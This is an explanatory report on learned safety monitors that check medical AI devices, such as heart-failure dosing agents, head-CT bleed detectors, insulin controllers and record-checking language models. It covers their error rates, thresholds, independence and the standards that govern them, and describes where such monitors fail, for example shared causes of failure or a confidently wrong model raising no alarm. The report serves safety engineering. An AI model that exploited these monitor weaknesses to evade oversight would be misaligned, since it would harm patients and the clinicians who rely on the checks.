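# Independent verification of learned safety monitors in medical AI devices

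## What is a learned safety monitor, and what is independent verification?

A learned safety monitor is a trained model that watches another AI system and flags, blocks or escalates outputs that look unsafe. For example, an AI agent might manage a heart failure patient's treatment between clinic visits. The agent reads the patient's latest blood pressure and kidney tests and proposes a higher dose of one drug. Before the prescription changes, a second model, the monitor, examines the patient's data and the proposal, and either lets the change proceed or routes it to a clinician. The example follows a call for teams to build both models, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical technology for the US government. One wrong adjustment can put a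 patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an arrhythmia, according to Atman Health (2026), a company building one of the agents.

The *primary function* is the part of the device that the monitor watches. Here it proposes a dose, but in other devices it may produce a diagnosis, a recommendation or an action. The *monitor* is the model that checks the proposal. In this example it is also a *supervisory agent*, a learned monitor, usually built on a language model, that reviews another AI agent's actions and can escalate or stop them. When the monitor intervenes, the device falls back to a *safe state*, which here means that the old prescription stays in place and a clinician looks at the case. As a more drastic fallback, ARPA-H also wants the supervisory agent to trigger a hard stop and a switch to "safe mode" if the other agent's clinical reasoning deteriorates.

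A safe state can still cause harm. When a monitor flags an AI reading of a brain scan as doubtful, the radiologist reads the scan in the usual way, and the main loss is time. In heart failure, staying on the old prescription may harm the patient. Treatment uses four classes of drug, which clinicians have to introduce and increase over months, and Atman Health cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. A monitor that keeps sending correct dose increases to a slow queue would leave such patients under-treated.

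Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers of dependable systems have long used monitors to observe a system's inputs, states and outputs and check them against safety properties that experts specified in advance. This works well when engineers can measure the system's state and name the hazards. For example, an infusion pump can have a fixed maximum flow rate. It works badly for tasks like image recognition, where there is no simple alternative to the neural network for checking its answer, and where a rule about the values of individual neurons would be meaningless to a safety engineer. Engineers have therefore turned to learned monitors, which pick up statistical patterns that link a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals to a risk of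 failure.

A safety monitor can look for mispredictions or for danger, and one can occur without the other. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing methods for looking for mistakes by the learned component when they should look for violations of the whole system's safety requirements. A heart-failure agent that books a routine appointment a week late has made an error that will probably hurt nobody. A dose increase that follows the guideline may be dangerous for a patient who has been vomiting for two days. ARPA-H asks its supervisory agent, which is a monitor of this sort, to assess both the accuracy of an output and its clinical risk.

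### Single cases and whole populations

The monitor in the heart-failure case is a gate that decides on each proposal separately, before anything reaches the patient. Other monitors track many cases to detect *drift*, a change over time in the patients, the equipment or the device's accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for human overseers. In its framework, real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs before they do harm, while systemic oversight uses data from many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. For example, with an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report provides real-time oversight, and a safety officer who tracks the tool's performance over many scans provides systemic oversight.

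Gates and drift monitors miss different things. A gate may never react to a slow decline in which each case looks ordinary, and a drift monitor doesn't help the patient whose scan the device misread yesterday. Drift monitors also tend to rely on indirect evidence. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* explains that tracking a device's accuracy is impractical because establishing the true diagnosis can mean following each patient for years and ordering tests beyond standard care. Many drift monitors therefore compare new data with old. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* surveys earlier systems, including some that track compressed representations of the images, some that track shifts in the device's predictions, and some that add the technical data stored with each scan. An alarm from a monitor like these means that the population has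 changed, but someone still has to check whether the device has got worse.

### Four outcomes of a gate

The primary function is either right or wrong, and the monitor either flags its output or passes it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows counts for each outcome from a Stanford study, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a monitor alongside a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on 2,919 head CT studies. The monitor consists of five models, each trained to do the same job as the detector. The more of them that agree with the detector, the more a radiologist can trust its answer. The table assumes that a single disagreeing model is enough to raise a flag. Its last column gives the harm each outcome can do, using the heart-failure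 agent as the example.

| Outcome | Output | Monitor | Scans | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | Wrong | Flags | 454 | Delay and extra work; full harm if the clinician approves the output anyway |
| Missed error | Wrong | Passes | 138 | The patient gets the wrong drug or dose, and the check lends it false credibility |
| False alarm | Right | Flags | 848 | A needed treatment waits; clinicians learn to dismiss flags |
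| Correct pass | Right | Passes | 1,479 | None directly, though a long run of passes may make people stop checking |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans and the monitor flagged 454 of them, so its *monitor sensitivity*, the share of the primary function's errors that it flags, was 77%. It missed the other 138, which were 23% of the detector's errors. Fang and colleagues fairly describe these misses as a small percentage of cases (4%), since there were 2,919 scans in all, but the 23% matters more for judging a safety monitor. The monitor also flagged 36% of the detector's correct answers, and only about one flag in three pointed to a real error.

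Fang and colleagues do not recommend such a sensitive setting. They treat a positive result as doubtful only when at most two of the five models agree with it, and a negative result only when none does. False alarms then fall to between 0.14% and 1.4%, depending on the type of result and on how common bleeding is among the patients. The stricter setting cannot catch more errors than the loose one, and will normally catch fewer. Moving the threshold changed the whole table without any retraining, so a figure for monitor sensitivity is of little use without the matching figure for false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which a monitor is so restrictive that every input triggers a warning, making the system safe but useless. With such a monitor, a clinician would have to approve every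 output of the heart-failure agent, which is the arrangement ARPA-H wants to leave behind.

The table leaves out three complications. First, catching an error does not by itself prevent harm, because the clinician who receives the case still has to reject the proposal. *ClinGuard* (2026) notes that this kind of human review is prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with what the computer suggests. Second, a gate that only examines proposals cannot catch omissions, such as when the agent should have lowered a dose but proposed nothing. This is presumably why ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to evaluate the patient's inputs as well and to assess the risk of inaction. Third, filling in the columns requires knowing which outputs were right. Qualified reviewers decide this in a process called *adjudication*, and two competent cardiologists can disagree about a drug dose.

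### Verification and validation

Developers of medical software have to both verify and validate it. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines *verification* as providing objective evidence that the product of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase. *Validation* provides objective evidence that the specifications fit the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently meet those specifications. Fernando's *What's So Special About Medical AI, Anyway?*, a guide from the testing company UL Solutions, sums up verification as "Did I build the product right?" and validation as "Did I build the right product?" The quality regulation behind the FDA guidance changed in February 2026, but Fernando still uses both terms for current medical AI.

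A monitor needs both verification and validation. Suppose the specification for the heart-failure monitor requires it to flag 95% of the dosing errors in a reference set and to answer within a second. Verification establishes whether it meets those requirements. The monitor could meet them and still fail patients. The reference set might include very few people with advanced kidney disease, the monitor might raise so many flags that clinicians click through them, or a flagged case might sit in a queue from Friday evening to Monday while the patient stays on a harmful dose. These are failures of validation, and only a study of the monitor in use, or in similar conditions, will reveal them.

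Validation without verification has a different weakness. A hospital might run the agent and its monitor for six months and find fewer emergency admissions than before. If nobody had checked that the monitor flags what its specification requires, the monitor might have contributed nothing to this result. The agent may have made few errors in those months, and the monitor may have missed them.

Both checks must be repeated when the software changes. When FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 of them to software failures, and 192 of those came from defects that developers had introduced while changing the software after its release. FDA therefore expects manufacturers to re-establish validation after any change, even a small one. In a monitored device, an update to the primary function can change the kinds of error that function makes, so the evidence for the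 monitor may no longer hold even if the monitor itself is unchanged.

### Two meanings of independence

The word "independent" has two senses in this field, and both can appear in a single document. ARPA-H asks for an "independent oversight agent", meaning one that is separate from the device it monitors. It also provides for an "Independent Verification & Validation" partner, meaning one that is separate from the people who built the system being tested.

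In this report, *separation* means that the monitor and the device share no parts, data, people or causes through which one fault could disable both. *Independent assessment* means that the people who examine the monitor did not build it and do not gain from its approval. FDA has long favoured independent assessment. Its 2002 guidance calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and prefers an independent evaluation wherever possible, especially for higher-risk uses. The guidance also accepts evaluation by a firm's own staff if they took no part in the design. These staff meet only half of the definition, because their employer gains if the monitor passes.

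The Stanford monitor is largely separate from the commercial detector it checks, but its assessment was not independent. Its five models receive the same scan as the detector and produce their own answers, without access to the detector's weights, training data or intermediate results. However, the group that built the monitor also helped to set its thresholds, ran the test and reported the results. This does not suggest that the numbers are wrong, but it does mean that the evidence comes from people with a stake in the design.

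One team in ADVOCATE illustrates the reverse case, in which the assessor is independent of the developer but the check is part of the device. ARPA-H has contracted the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the programme's systems from outside. One of those systems, from the company Updoc, has an agent containing clinician-built rules that check every proposed action against approved protocols before it goes ahead. A wrong entry in the patient's record, or a misunderstanding within the company about what a protocol requires, could lead the agent to propose a wrong action and the rules to approve it.

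Updoc's check consists of rules, but learned monitors can also lack separation, and more completely. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) defines a mechanism for AI prescribing in which the agent halts and hands the case to a clinician when its own confidence falls below a threshold. An outside laboratory could test this mechanism impartially, but the warning would still come from the model whose error is in question, and a model that is confidently wrong gives no warning. The laboratory could measure this weakness, but removing it would require a change in the design.

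### The central difficulty

Developers add a monitor because they cannot fully verify the primary function, but they cannot fully verify a learned monitor either. FDA held in 2002 that testing alone typically cannot verify even ordinary software completely, and that nobody can complete a validation without an established requirements specification. Learned software often lacks that specification because, as Dario and colleagues observe, engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the operating domain well and have to let a model learn from examples. If a system has a clear safety specification, a monitor can raise an alarm when the system breaks it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* explains that where there are only samples, the monitor has to predict from them whether the current input is safe. That prediction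 can fail on cases that nobody thought to collect, and a second learned monitor added to check the first would have the same problem.

Fixed rules partly solve this problem. The supervisory layer in *ClinGuard* applies deterministic rules to clinical agents, so its behavior is highly reproducible across hospitals and an assessor can verify it in the ordinary sense. Its developers have tested it only on past records and claim no proven safety benefit. But rules cover only the hazards that someone has written down, and the main reason to use a learned monitor is to catch the others. The evidence one can reasonably ask for from a learned monitor is therefore statistical. It should show, across enough adjudicated cases, that the monitor catches a known share of the device's errors with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and that it does not tend to fail on the same cases as the device.

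## How do learned monitors in medical devices work?

A monitor has to assess an output when nobody knows the right answer, so it relies on indirect evidence. Some monitors measure how unusual the patient's data are. Others measure how uncertain the device's output is, or how much it differs from the outputs of several other models. In insulin delivery, monitors forecast how a dose will affect the patient's blood glucose, and in clinical writing, language models compare a text with the patient's record. All of these produce a score or a verdict, and someone has to decide which results should make the monitor intervene.

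### Scoring unusual inputs

An input monitor receives the same inputs as the device and scores how much they differ from the device's training data. It is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. For example, a detector trained on adult head scans will still return an answer for an infant's scan, and the answer may not indicate that the scan was unlike those it was trained on.

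Comparing scans pixel by pixel works badly, because a slight turn of the head changes almost every pixel. The monitor instead works with *features*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Developers run the training cases through the network and record two things: the average of each feature, written μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new input x with features f(x), the monitor can then compute the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data:

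D(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on how the features vary together. Suppose a monitor uses only two features, the blood levels of creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail, and suppose their correlation in the training data is 0.8. A patient with both values two standard deviations above average gets a distance of 2.1. A patient whose creatinine is two standard deviations above average and whose urea is two below gets 6.3, even though each value is no more unusual by itself. This combination is rare and might mean that the laboratory mixed up two samples.

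To set the threshold, developers score a fresh batch of ordinary cases and pick a cut-off that, say, 95% of them fall below. If the two kidney features follow a bell curve, this cut-off is about 2.4, so the monitor passes the first patient and flags the second. The device usually withholds its answer on a flagged case and refers the case to a clinician. Developers need no examples of device errors to do all this, which makes input monitors cheap to build. But the method only fixes the share of ordinary cases that the monitor will flag, here 5%. Developers still need adjudicated cases to find out how many of the device's errors the monitor will catch.

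A monitor can take its features from the device's own network if it has access to the device's internals. For a closed commercial product, it has to take them from a separate network, and an input with unusual features in one network may have ordinary features in the other.

Input monitors tend to miss errors on ordinary-looking inputs, such as a routine scan with a tiny bleed, and they can also miss differences between patients that don't appear in the data. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) point out in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that patients differ in metabolic traits that a dosing algorithm cannot observe. Two people with identical glucose readings may respond very differently to the same dose of insulin, but an input monitor using only those readings would give both the same score.

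### Measuring uncertainty and disagreement

A confidence monitor scores the device's answer by how strongly the device, or a group of models, supports it. The simplest kind uses the device's own output. An image classifier typically converts its raw outputs into scores that add up to one, and the monitor flags any case where the highest score is below, say, 0.8. This is only useful if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Developers check this on labelled cases and rescale the scores if necessary.

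Other methods measure how stable the answer is. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble also uses the spread of answers, but they come from several versions of one model, each trained from different random starting values.

Fang and colleagues note that all these methods need the training data, the model's weights or its intermediate outputs, and a hospital that buys a brain-bleed detector normally gets none of these. The FDA-cleared detector in their study only gives a yes or no for each scan and marks the suspicious slices. The Stanford monitor, which they call an ensembled monitoring model, therefore uses five models of its own.

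The five models are three-dimensional image networks of different designs and depths. Fang and colleagues trained them on 18,370 head CT studies from a public competition that the Radiological Society of North America ran in 2019, in which about 41% of the studies showed bleeding. The test scans came from Stanford. Each model reads a scan in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its scores over the blocks and answers yes or no. Agreement with the detector can then take six values, from 0% (no model agrees) to 100% (all five do), and these translate into three messages for the radiologist:

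| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 100% agreement | 60% or 80% | 0%, 20% or 40% |
| No bleeding | 100% agreement | 20% to 80% | 0% |

Radiologists helped choose these thresholds after seeing how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. Only decreased confidence flags a scan and sends it back for an ordinary reading.

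The detector and all five models agreed on more than half the test scans. The detector was wrong on 8.5% of these, compared with 20% of the whole test set, so agreement is evidence that the answer is right. However, the published counts imply that 532 of the detector's 592 errors were missed bleeds and 60 were false reports of bleeding. On 117 of the missed bleeds, all five models made the same mistake, so bleeding was present in 12% of the 964 scans on which the detector and all five models found none. These were mostly very faint bleeds or scans with misleading features, and they came with the monitor's most reassuring message.

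The 12% depends heavily on the test set, in which 45% of the patients had bleeding. If only 5% had it and the error rates stayed the same, the share of bleeds among these unanimous negatives would drop to about 0.9%. Prevalence also largely determines whether the alerts are worth having. Fang and colleagues resampled their test cases to imitate three levels of prevalence, and compared the gain in accuracy from reviewing the doubtful cases with the rate of false alarms:

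| Patients with bleeding | Gain, detector says bleeding | False alarms | Gain, detector says no bleeding | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy without the monitor. The 38% gain looks large because the starting point is low. Based on the detector's error rates in the test, only about 46% of its positive results are right when 5% of patients have bleeding, and the monitor would raise this to about 63%. At the same prevalence, 98% of the detector's negative results are already right, so the monitor can improve them only slightly.

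Fang and colleagues conclude that the alerts help with positive results at every prevalence, but with negative results only at 30%. They compare the two percentages directly, which treats a needless second look as being as bad as a misread scan. At 5% prevalence, alerts on negative results lead to roughly three or four needless reviews for each missed bleed that a radiologist then finds. A hospital might gladly accept that, because a missed brain bleed can kill. But the calculation assumes that the radiologist gets every reviewed case right, so the gains are upper limits. It also doesn't compare radiologists who receive the alerts with radiologists who don't, some of whom would have found the missed bleeds anyway.

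The gain for negative results would apply mainly to in-patients. Fang and colleagues report that, in the hospital's own count of 8,935 studies from 2024, bleeding appeared in 35% of in-patient scans and only 6.5% of emergency scans. Stanford Medicine's public summary, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, instead places this gain at the prevalence typical of emergency departments.

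The monitor's quality also depends on how it is trained. It improved with more models, up to four or five, and with more training scans, up to about 10,000. But at 5% prevalence, large models trained on all the data did worse than large models trained on a quarter of it, probably because they had fit too closely to the 41% prevalence of the competition data. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report that performance differed by gender, age and race, which they attribute to under-represented groups in the training data or to mismatches between the training and test populations.

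Agreement also depends on factors other than disease. Fang and colleagues analysed 281 scans and found that the volume of blood mattered most for positive cases. For negative cases, the best predictors of full agreement were brain size, the patient's age and the rotation of the image. A flag on a negative scan may therefore reflect how the patient lay in the scanner more than whether the detector's answer is correct.

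With the same thresholds, the monitor gave similar results for another detector, an open-source model that came second in the 2019 competition. Extending the monitor to another disease would take a new labelled dataset and five new models.

### Forecasting harm in insulin delivery

An automated insulin system, often called an artificial pancreas, acts every five minutes, while a bleed detector gives one answer per scan. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death, while too little damages tissue over time. The effects of a wrong dose take hours to show, so a monitor that can forecast them has time to intervene.

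*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early design that combines expert rules with thresholds learned from data. The monitor sits between the controller and the pump, where it reads glucose values and insulin commands without access to the controller's code. From these it works out the glucose level, the *insulin on board* (insulin from earlier doses that is still active), and the rate of change of each.

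Twelve rules define which commands are unsafe in which situations. For example, one rule forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling while the insulin on board is rising and already above a limit β. Experts can write the rule, but the right value of β varies from patient to patient, so the monitor learns it from simulated runs that ended in harm. For each harmful run, the training procedure computes the margin r, which is the observed insulin on board minus β. A negative margin means that the limit is too high and the rule would have missed the run. A large positive margin means that the limit is so low that the rule will also fire on safe commands. The procedure picks the β that minimises the average of

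loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

This loss is lowest, about 0.38, when r is near 0.5. It rises to 1.15 at r = 2 and to 5.4 at r = −2, so the procedure penalises a missed hazard much more than an equally large error towards caution.

When a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it. If the danger is too much insulin, the pump delivers none. In the experiments, when the danger was too little insulin, the pump delivered a fixed maximum dose. Zhou and colleagues chose this to keep the comparison with other monitors fair, but a better correction would depend on the situation.

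The monitor was tested on 20 virtual patients, in two combinations of a controller and a glucose simulator. Each patient's controller was given 882 faults, one per simulated night. Each fault set the insulin output to zero, froze the sensor reading, pushed a value to its limit, or shifted a value. Without a monitor, 34% of the runs in the first simulator and 39% in the second became hazardous. In the first simulator, this happened about three hours after the fault on average.

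The monitor missed at most 2% of the hazards and raised false alarms on about 1% or less of the five-minute readings. These false alarms add up for someone who wears the device while sleeping. Over a whole simulated night, the false-alarm rate was 12% in one simulator and 10% in the other.

Detecting a hazard turned out to be much easier than preventing it. The comparison below uses the same correction method for every monitor:

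| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Physiological model looking one step ahead | 4.3% | 123 |

The monitor with learned thresholds warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average but prevented only about half of them. One reason is that a pump can add or withhold insulin but cannot remove what it has already injected. The decision tree warned even earlier, but its many false alarms led to corrections that harmed virtual patients who had been safe. False alarms are more serious here than in radiology because the monitor acts on them without a human checking them first.

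The learned thresholds also have to fit the patient. Zhou and colleagues compared personal thresholds with thresholds learned from a group of other patients. For the three patients whose results they report in detail, the monitor missed 0% to 2% of the hazards with personal thresholds and 21% to 28% with group thresholds. A newly diagnosed patient has no personal data yet, so the monitor would be least effective at first.

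Its successor, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025), replaces the fixed rules with learned forecasts. Two neural networks predict the patient's glucose and insulin on board from recent readings and commands. One predicts 30 minutes ahead and is more accurate, while the other predicts two hours ahead and leaves more time to act. If either network predicts glucose outside the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, the monitor plans a gradual path back to the target range, and a third network converts this path into insulin doses. Training still uses expert knowledge, penalising the networks for physiologically implausible forecasts and for corrections that break the safety rules.

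In 6,545 simulated runs that had ended in a hazard, this monitor prevented 92.8% of the hazards. A purely rule-based monitor prevented 50.9%, and the same system without the expert knowledge prevented 52.7%. Glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe low glucose. The 92.8% is not directly comparable with the 54% from 2021, because the two studies define a hazard differently.

The 30-minute forecaster missed no hazards, but the test conditions were easier than real use. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each virtual patient on three quarters of that patient's runs and tested it on the remaining quarter, which contained the same kinds of fault. In both the 2021 and the 2023 study, the virtual patients didn't eat or exercise during the run, and the monitor received correct sensor readings. On data from 45 people in a clinical trial, the forecasts were off by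 about 6 mg/dL, which is encouraging, but the real datasets contain too few hazards to test whether the monitor predicts them.

Kwon and colleagues trained eight kinds of dosing algorithm designed to respect safety limits, and found that algorithms that had kept within the limits in training often broke them with new simulated patients. Their monitor, which they call a shield, forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the doses that the algorithm rates highest. The forecaster adapts to a new patient without retraining, by finding the mixture of stored typical glucose responses that best fits the patient's recent history. For strong dosing algorithms, the shield increased the time that patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13% to 14%, again only in simulation.

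The shield's thresholds show how much judgement goes into a monitor of this kind:

- At or above 80 mg/dL, the shield checks the forecasts and penalises doses that would lead to dangerously low or high glucose. Low glucose begins at 70, so the extra 10 allows for forecasting errors. The penalty makes a bad dose unlikely but does not rule it out.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, the shield is off, because small errors in this zone made it recommend sugar again and again.
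- Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and calls for fast-acting carbohydrates, whatever the forecast.

The middle zone, between 70 and 60 mg/dL, is a weakness because the patient already has low glucose and the dosing algorithm runs unsupervised.

### Checking text against the record

When an AI system writes a discharge summary or justifies a change of drug, none of the monitors above can check whether what it writes is true. A second language model can compare each claim with the patient's record. The best-documented example is a Stanford system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues tested against clinicians' judgement in *VeriFact* (2025).

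The system splits the text into statements, either whole sentences or simpler claims such as "the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". It splits the patient's clinical notes in the same way and stores the facts in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and a language model labels the statement as supported, not supported, or not addressed by the record. In one example, a summary included the claim that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had done it for a procedure, so the system marked the claim as unsupported and explained why.

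The model picks a verdict on each statement directly, without a numerical threshold. The closest equivalent to a sensitivity setting is the number of facts it retrieves. Retrieving more facts brought its verdicts closer to those of clinicians, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50 facts. For a whole document, a hospital could set a minimum share of supported statements and send anything below it back for revision. Chung and colleagues suggest such a use but measured only the verdicts.

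The test used 100 patients from a public database of intensive-care records. Each patient had two summaries of the hospital stay, one by the original clinician and one by a language model, and together these produced 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging the statements, with three assigned to each. The majority view counted as correct, and additional physicians settled 478 statements on which the three had disagreed.

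| Summaries by a language model | System agrees with the final verdict | Clinicians agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues' results do not quite establish their conclusion that the system exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. Their abstract compares the system's best result, for whole sentences, with the clinicians' best result, for simple claims. On simple claims alone, the two scores are level. The scores also measure different things. The system's score is its agreement with a verdict that three or more people reached together, whereas the clinicians' score is agreement between individuals, whose separate mistakes lower it. A fair test would compare each clinician with a consensus that left that clinician out.

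A bigger problem with using these percentages to judge a safety monitor is that most statements in the machine-written summaries were correct, so a checker could agree with clinicians most of the time while missing many of the errors. Its handling of unsupported statements matters more, but among claims from these summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, agreement between clinicians fell to 34%. The system also had trouble with this group, often confusing statements that the record contradicts with statements that the record doesn't mention, although either verdict would be enough to make a clinician look again.

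The system did worse on summaries written by human clinicians. Even with the two negative verdicts merged, it agreed with the final verdict on only about 79% of statements. The clinicians had drawn on conversations and on notes from other departments that were missing from the database, so the database contained no support for many true statements. Something similar would happen whenever a doctor edits a machine-written draft and adds what the patient said that morning.

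The design has three further limits. The system examines only what is proposed, so it cannot notice an omission, such as a missing drug allergy. It also treats the record as true, so it will confirm an old misdiagnosis that someone copied from note to note. Finally, it checks the facts given for a decision but not the decision itself. Suppose the heart-failure agent proposes more spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium, because the patient's last potassium was 4.2. The checker can confirm the 4.2 from the record, but it would need to search treatment guidelines as well to judge whether the dose should go up. Chung and colleagues think their method would work on other collections of documents but have not tested this.

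A language model can also review a device's past results. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as a monitor for a commercial bleed detector in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, using 332,809 head CT examinations from 37 American radiology practices. The study included more than a hundred times as many scans as the Stanford test, but it was retrospective.

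### Choosing between the designs

The four designs catch different errors, so a device may need several of them. If the heart-failure agent proposed that increase in spironolactone, an input monitor could flag an implausible set of blood results, and an ensemble could show that other models would keep the dose unchanged. A forecaster could predict that the patient's potassium will rise too far, and a language model could detect that the agent had cited last year's potassium result. The table compares the requirements and capabilities of each design.

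| Design | Access to the device's internals | Need for labelled errors | Speed | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Only if it uses the device's own features | None to build it, but some to measure how many errors it catches | Fast enough to run before the device answers | Errors on unusual patients, images or measurements |
| Confidence monitor | Needed for methods based on the device's own uncertainty; not needed for the ensemble of Fang and colleagues | Labelled diagnoses to train an ensemble, and known device errors to set its thresholds | Runs alongside the device | Errors on borderline cases where models disagree |
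| Insulin hazard predictor | None; it reads sensor values and commands | Many harmful runs, which in practice come from simulation | Under a millisecond per check for the 2021 monitor, with about two hours' warning | Doses that will push glucose out of the safe range |
| Language-model checker | None; it reads the text and the record | None to build it, but many adjudicated statements to test it | Slower, with a search and a model verdict for every statement | Claims that the record contradicts or does not contain |

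## What has to be separated for a monitor to be independent?

A monitor is useful only if it still works when the device fails. The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, had electrical and mechanical interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam whatever its software did. Its successor, the Therac-25, left most of this protection to software, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Investigators later found one of the responsible software errors in the Therac-20 as well, where the interlocks had stopped it from hurting anyone.

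### What the standards require

Three standards apply this principle to medical devices, but their committees had conventional engineering in mind rather than learned monitors.

IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing and maintaining medical software, broadly puts software in Class A if its failure cannot injure anyone, Class B if it can cause a minor injury, and Class C if it can kill or seriously injure someone. Every part of a system takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer segregates the parts and explains why the segregation works. *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, an article by the software-testing tool vendor LDRA, quotes the standard's 2015 amendment as accepting "any mechanism that prevents one SOFTWARE ITEM from negatively affecting another", so separate hardware is optional.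 In an insulin pump, for example, the dose check and the display can share a processor if the operating system protects the check's memory and guarantees it enough processor time.

Software that implements a risk control takes its class from the risk it controls, so a monitor that guards against fatal potassium levels is Class C even if it is small. Safeguards outside the software can lower the class of the software they guard, which saves developers work and gives them a reason to present a monitor as more separate than it is.

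ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers risk management for all medical devices. Under the standard, manufacturers should first try to design a hazard out, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. A monitor is a protective measure. The manufacturer has to verify that it is in place and works, and check whether it creates new hazards. That last check would have been a problem for the insulin monitor based on a decision tree, which caused 227 new hazards in simulation. The standard leaves the manufacturer to judge how separate a protective measure has to be.

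IEC 60601-1 covers medical electrical equipment, which includes an insulin pump but not a software-only heart-failure agent. The standard requires equipment to remain safe when any single fault occurs. Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011), a guide from a testing company, describes two ways to meet this requirement. The equipment can have a single safeguard with a negligible probability of failure, so a monitor that misses a substantial share of errors can't fill that role. Alternatively, the equipment can remain safe after the first fault, provided that the fault is detected before a second safeguard fails.

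The second route suits a pump with a monitor only if the controller and the monitor can't fail from the same cause and the monitor's own failures are detected. If one faulty glucose sensor misleads both, that single fault can harm the patient. If the monitor silently stops working, the patient notices no change, and the pump keeps delivering insulin until the controller also makes a mistake. To prevent this, the pump could regularly send the monitor a dose request that it should reject. Laboratory tests may not reveal a shared weakness because, as Intertek notes, testers apply only one fault at a time. A tester who disables the controller and then, separately, the monitor will find that the pump copes with each failure.

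As of October 2026, none of these standards has a newer edition in force. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) in 2025. IEC 62304 still consists of the 2006 text and its 2015 amendment. IEC (2026) aims to publish a second edition in 2028, but the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, does not expect a final draft until that year and thinks publication may slip to 2029. IEC 60601-1 is still in its amended third edition, and a fourth is due in 2030.

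The new edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to settle how to separate learned software. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a webinar with Christian Kaestner, who is helping to draft the standard, presents the limited role of AI in the new edition as deliberate. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's guide to the draft, reports that the AI material is now in an annex that adds no requirements. The guide also says the committee's design specification would put any software that implements a risk control in the stricter of two new levels. That would include every monitor that acts as a gate.

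### The doer and the checker

Engineers of aircraft, trains and cars often pair a complicated component with a simple one. In the *doer and checker* pattern, the doer proposes an action and the checker accepts or rejects it. The doer can be as complex as its developers like, because only the checker has to guarantee safety, and it is simple enough to verify. LDRA's article calls such a checker a "guardian" and argues that developers can build one with existing safety methods even if the doer is an AI model.

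The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. The high-performance controller normally runs the system, and the trusted controller takes over when the system approaches a state from which the trusted controller could no longer recover it. In an insulin pump, stopping delivery is a simple and trusted action, but it comes too late if the insulin already in the body is enough to cause dangerously low glucose. The switch would therefore have to depend on the amount of insulin in the body as well as the current glucose reading.

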